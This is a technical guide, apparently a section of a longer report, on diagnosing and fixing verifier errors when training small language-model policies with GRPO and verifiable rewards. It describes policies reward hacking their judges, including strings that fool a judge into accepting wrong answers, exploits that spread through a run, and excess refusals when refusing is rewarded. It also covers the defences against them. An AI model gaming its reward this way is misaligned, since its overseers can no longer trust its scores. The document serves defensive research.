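| Many groups have identical rewards | Prompts are too easy or too hard, or the judge misses differences | The oracle's grades for those groups |
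| Responses grow longer but not more accurate | The reward or the loss calculation favours length | Tokens per correct answer |
| Responses to a prompt become uniform | The policy has settled on one way of answering | One complete group, read side by side |
| The policy often declines to answer | The verifier rejects correct answers, or refusals earn too much | Recall on the answers it does give |
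| Both rewards rise but test accuracy falls | Training and testing format the prompt differently | Format errors in the test, compared with training |

If both rewards are flat even though many groups have mixed rewards, the fault may be in the software. Verma describes a bug in which the program that generates rollouts does not receive the updated parameters. Training continues without an error message, but the reward never moves. A quick first test is to run the same prompt before and after a few updates, with randomness switched off, and check whether the response changes.

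Responses can grow longer because of how the loss is calculated rather than because of the judge, in which case changing the rubric would not fix the problem. Verma found that averaging the loss over all tokens in a batch favoured long correct answers, and recommends averaging within each response first.

Sources disagree about entropy, which measures how evenly the policy spreads its probability over possible next tokens. Verma calls it the most predictive warning sign and suggests intervening if it stays below 0.10 for about ten steps. Verma's thresholds come from one practitioner's runs and are meant as starting points. Gupta and Joshi advise against relying on entropy as a sign of health. Entropy also falls when a policy becomes confident in correct answers, so a low value justifies reading some rollouts but is not enough to justify stopping the run.

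### Control runs with random rewards

A rising oracle reward shows that the policy improved, but not that the verifier's judgements caused the improvement. A control run can test this by assigning rewards at random and keeping everything else the same. Random rewards give J = 0, so the random-error model predicts no systematic learning.

Training with random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, about three-quarters of the 29.1-point gain from true rewards, but did not help other model families much. Gupta and Joshi report that the Qwen gains mostly disappeared on AIME 2025, a newer competition set. Researchers have proposed three explanations.

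GRPO's clipping may be one reason accuracy can rise regardless of the reward. With a clip range of 0.2, a token at 2% probability reaches the upper limit at 2.4%, while a token at 90% can never reach its limit, which would be 108%. Random updates may therefore strengthen whatever the model already tends to write. This Qwen model tends to work through problems as code, and if that habit helps, strengthening it raises accuracy.

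Another problem is contamination, meaning that the model saw the test questions before the experiment. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) showed models the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem. Gupta and Joshi report that Qwen2.5-Math-7B reconstructed the remaining text for 54.6% of the problems and Llama3.1-8B for 3.8%. They also report that only correct rewards gave stable gains on an uncontaminated benchmark. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) found a similar split between models with deliberately incorrect rewards, which improved Qwen3-8B but not Llama-3.1-8B or OLMo-2-7B.

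*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) instead attributes the gain to the model's strength. A strong model writes mostly correct rollouts, so random rewards reinforce fewer wrong ones. The paper finds the effect of clipping too small to explain the gain. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) shows that the model's strength cannot be the whole explanation through its effect on the rollouts. Two OLMo-2 checkpoints were trained on the same stored rollouts with the same random rewards, in 16 paired runs of 500 updates each, and ended with different results. The same number of correct rollouts was rewarded by chance for both, so the difference must come from the checkpoints themselves.

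The evidence for contamination on MATH-500 is strong, but the explanations can all be partly right. True rewards beat random ones by 7.7 points, which is the useful figure for comparing rewards. A reward for format alone is a second useful control because it measures how much of a gain comes from presenting answers properly.

These controls also need a second model family and a benchmark published after the model's training data was collected. Of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey that train a policy, 44 use a Qwen model, so a result may depend more on Qwen than on the verifier.

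### Testing before and after on equal terms

The untrained and trained policies should be tested with the same prompt format, response length, sampling settings and number of attempts. Suppose a policy solves each problem 30% of the time. If it gets eight attempts per problem, at least one attempt will succeed 94% of the time (1 − 0.7⁸). Comparing one attempt before training with eight attempts after would therefore show a gain of 64 percentage points even if training had changed nothing.

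The prompt format can also make the starting score too low. *Reasoning or Memorization?* found that Qwen base models did much worse with the official chat template than without it. A policy that only learns to handle the template will then appear to have improved at mathematics.

*The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Tu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) retested published models with one set of rules, averaging the results of 32 single attempts at each question.

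| Model | Test | Published score | Retested score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-RS3-1.5B | AIME24 | 46.7% | 30.9% |
| STILL-3-1.5B | AIME24 | 39.3% | 31.5% |
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | AIME24 | 43.1% | 38.5% |
| Nemotron-Research-Reasoning-Qwen-1.5B | AMC23 | 79.3% | 85.7% |

The last model scored higher in the retest than in its published result, so not all the published scores were inflated. The table shows how much the test procedure affects scores, but not how much each model gained from training. Tu and colleagues estimate that the seed and sampling settings alone can change the score on a test as small as AIME24 by 3 to 5 points.

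They also recommend counting unanswered questions. In a factual test of 14B models, above the size range considered here, an ordinary model left 1,136 questions unanswered and one trained with reinforcement learning left 103. On questions that both attempted, accuracy fell from 12.5% to 10.0%. Fine-tuning on reasoning examples without reinforcement learning had almost the same effect (102 unanswered, 10.5% accuracy), so either kind of training can make a model answer more questions without knowing more.

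### Penalising drift or sharp changes

The penalty on drift, or KL penalty, can slow reward hacking but also slows useful learning. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) compares it with a penalty on the gradient, the direction and size of the change that would raise the reward fastest. Its premise is that many exploits are narrow peaks in the reward. For example, an odd arrangement of brackets may fool a judge when a slightly different arrangement does not. A large gradient is a sign of the steep slopes around such a peak.

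The code calculates the gradient, shifts the parameters very slightly in the direction that lowers the reward, and calculates the gradient again on the same rollouts. It then restores the parameters and updates them with a combination of the two gradients. At the settings used for mathematics, the first gradient cancels out, leaving only the second. The update therefore has to work for nearby parameter values as well as the starting ones.

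The table shows GSM8K accuracy after training. The judge was a 1.5B model that saw the correct answer.

| Policy and reward | No penalty | KL penalty | Gradient regularisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B, rule | 52.1% | 44.2% | 56.2% |
| 1.5B, rule | 72.9% | 72.4% | 75.7% |
| 0.5B, judge | 20.7% | 24.2% | 41.0% |
| 1.5B, judge | 1.9% | 55.5% | 67.8% |

The KL penalty prevented the 1.5B policy from collapsing with the judge reward, but lowered the 0.5B policy's score by eight points with the rule-based reward. Gradient regularisation gave the best result in every row of the table. At both sizes, however, the rule-based reward without any penalty beat the judge reward with gradient regularisation, so using a good rule helps more than adding gradient regularisation to a judge.

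The 0.5B results are averages over three seeds, and the 1.5B results come from single runs. Ackermann and colleagues did not tune the strength of either penalty for these experiments, and a better-tuned KL penalty might have done less harm. Their reward also gave up to 3 points for format and only 2 for correctness, so gradient regularisation may partly have compensated for an unbalanced reward.

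Regularisation added little computation. In a related mathematics experiment, generating rollouts took 7.4 seconds per step, and regularisation lengthened the update from 0.06 to 0.15 seconds. For the 0.5B policy on GSM8K, training with regularisation and the 1.5B judge took 84 minutes on eight GPUs. Training without regularisation but with a 4B judge took 88 minutes and reached similar accuracy. The time saved is only 5%, but the similar accuracy suggests that regularisation can make up for a weaker judge.

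Without regularisation, the gradient grew as the 0.5B policy began to exploit its judge, so gradient size may also serve as an early warning. The method can fail if a judge accepts a broad range of wrong answers, because there is no narrow reward peak to avoid and the gradient can look normal while the policy learns the wrong thing.

### Fixing the errors themselves

| Error found | Remedy | Main limit |
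|---|---|---|
| Random wrong verdicts | Train longer, or correct for known error rates | Accuracy may stay lower on a fixed budget |
| Correct answers rejected for their form | Improve the parser, or recheck rejections with a judge | The judge adds false positives |
| Wrong reference answers | Recheck the references | Covers only the references checked |
| Tests that accept wrong programs | Repair the worst test suites | New tests may reject correct programs |
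| A phrase or format that fools the judge | Retrain the judge on examples of it | Other weaknesses remain |

Repairs can be cheap. Gupta and Joshi cite an automated procedure that fixed 9 of 11 exploitable programming tasks for $3.60, and an experiment in which securing the graders of tool-using agents reduced the exploit rate from 6.5% to 0.8% without lowering task success.

In one study, retraining a judge on its own mistakes greatly reduced false positives but did not eliminate them. Researchers searched for short strings that made the judge accept wrong answers, then trained it to reject them. Over ten seeds, the average number of false positives during GRPO fell from 655 to 42. The median fell less, from 168 to 40, so a few very bad runs account for much of the improvement in the average. Retraining also eliminated all eight collapses caused by false positives. But a fresh search found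 strings that the retrained judge still accepted 8.75% to 31% of the time, and the experiment used only one pairing of policy and judge.

Alternating between a cheap verifier and a trusted grader is more expensive. In Egashira and colleagues' experiments, using the trusted grader for one step in ten mostly prevented plateaus, but preventing a collapse took one step in two. At the earlier HealthBench price of $136 per step for Claude, the trusted steps would cost about $4,100 and $20,400 respectively over a 300-step run. Even with alternation, the trigger usually spread to every response, so the cheap verifier gave them all the same reward and only the trusted steps still trained the policy. At that point, replacing the cheap verifier makes more sense than continuing to alternate.

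*Verifier Errors in RLVR* uses trusted labels more sparingly. Its method adjusts each update to make known false positives less likely without slowing the growth of the acceptance rate. If the verifier never rejects a correct answer, every accepted response is either correct or a false positive, so any probability that the false positives lose goes to correct responses. In the 0.5B experiment, accuracy reached 97.2% when the method checked every accepted response and 95.2% when it checked a quarter of them. If a verifier accepts half of 1,024 rollouts, checking a quarter of the accepted ones against references would cost about $1.50 per step. However, the experiment was an easy case because it had one known type of error and the labels were always right.

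No remedy in Gupta and Joshi's survey has been shown to work against random errors, systematic errors and exploits at once. Only seven of the surveyed studies tested a defence against exploitable false positives during training.

### When to stop, go back or change the reward

A single bad check is a reason to grade another 200 rollouts straight away. The run should pause if the gap between the two rewards has clearly widened and the oracle reward is no longer rising. Reading the wrong responses that were accepted should then show whether the verifier or the rubric is at fault.

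If the policy has learned an exploit, training should resume from a checkpoint saved before the false-positive rate began to rise. The latest checkpoint already produces the exploit often, which makes it easier to reinforce again. Resuming with the same reward will probably repeat the problem, so the reward has to change first, and the new version should reject the stored examples of the exploit. Training rewards from before and after the change are not comparable, but oracle rewards are, provided the oracle's grader and instructions stay the same.

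More training steps are unlikely to help if both rewards stay flat over several checks. If every response in most groups is wrong, easier prompts or worked examples would help more than a new judge. If the oracle also scores most responses as correct, the policy has probably learned what it can from these prompts.

The checkpoint with the highest oracle reward also needs to be retested on new prompts, which removes the bias from picking the highest score. If 13 checkpoints were equally good and each was scored on 200 rollouts, the highest score would still be about 6 points too high on average. Verma saw the ranking of several models change when a test grew from 36 questions to 500.

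### What to report

Gupta and Joshi and Tu and colleagues each propose reporting standards. Combined and adapted to small policies, they suggest that a report should state:

- the policy's exact starting model and size, the training prompts, the group size, the number of steps and any KL penalty
- the verifier's version and settings, including the extraction rule or the judge's full prompt, and how often it failed to return a verdict
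- false-positive and false-negative rates on the policy's own responses at the start and end of training, with sample sizes and intervals
- the training reward and the oracle reward over time, and which model or person supplied the oracle grades
- results for the final checkpoint as well as the best one, from at least three seeds
- test scores before and after training with the same prompt format, length limit and number of attempts, along with the share of questions left unanswered
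- results for random and format-only rewards, a second model family and at least one benchmark newer than the model
- how much the scores change when a test judge gets differently worded instructions
- the cost of grading and training, including failed runs and any labels bought beforehand
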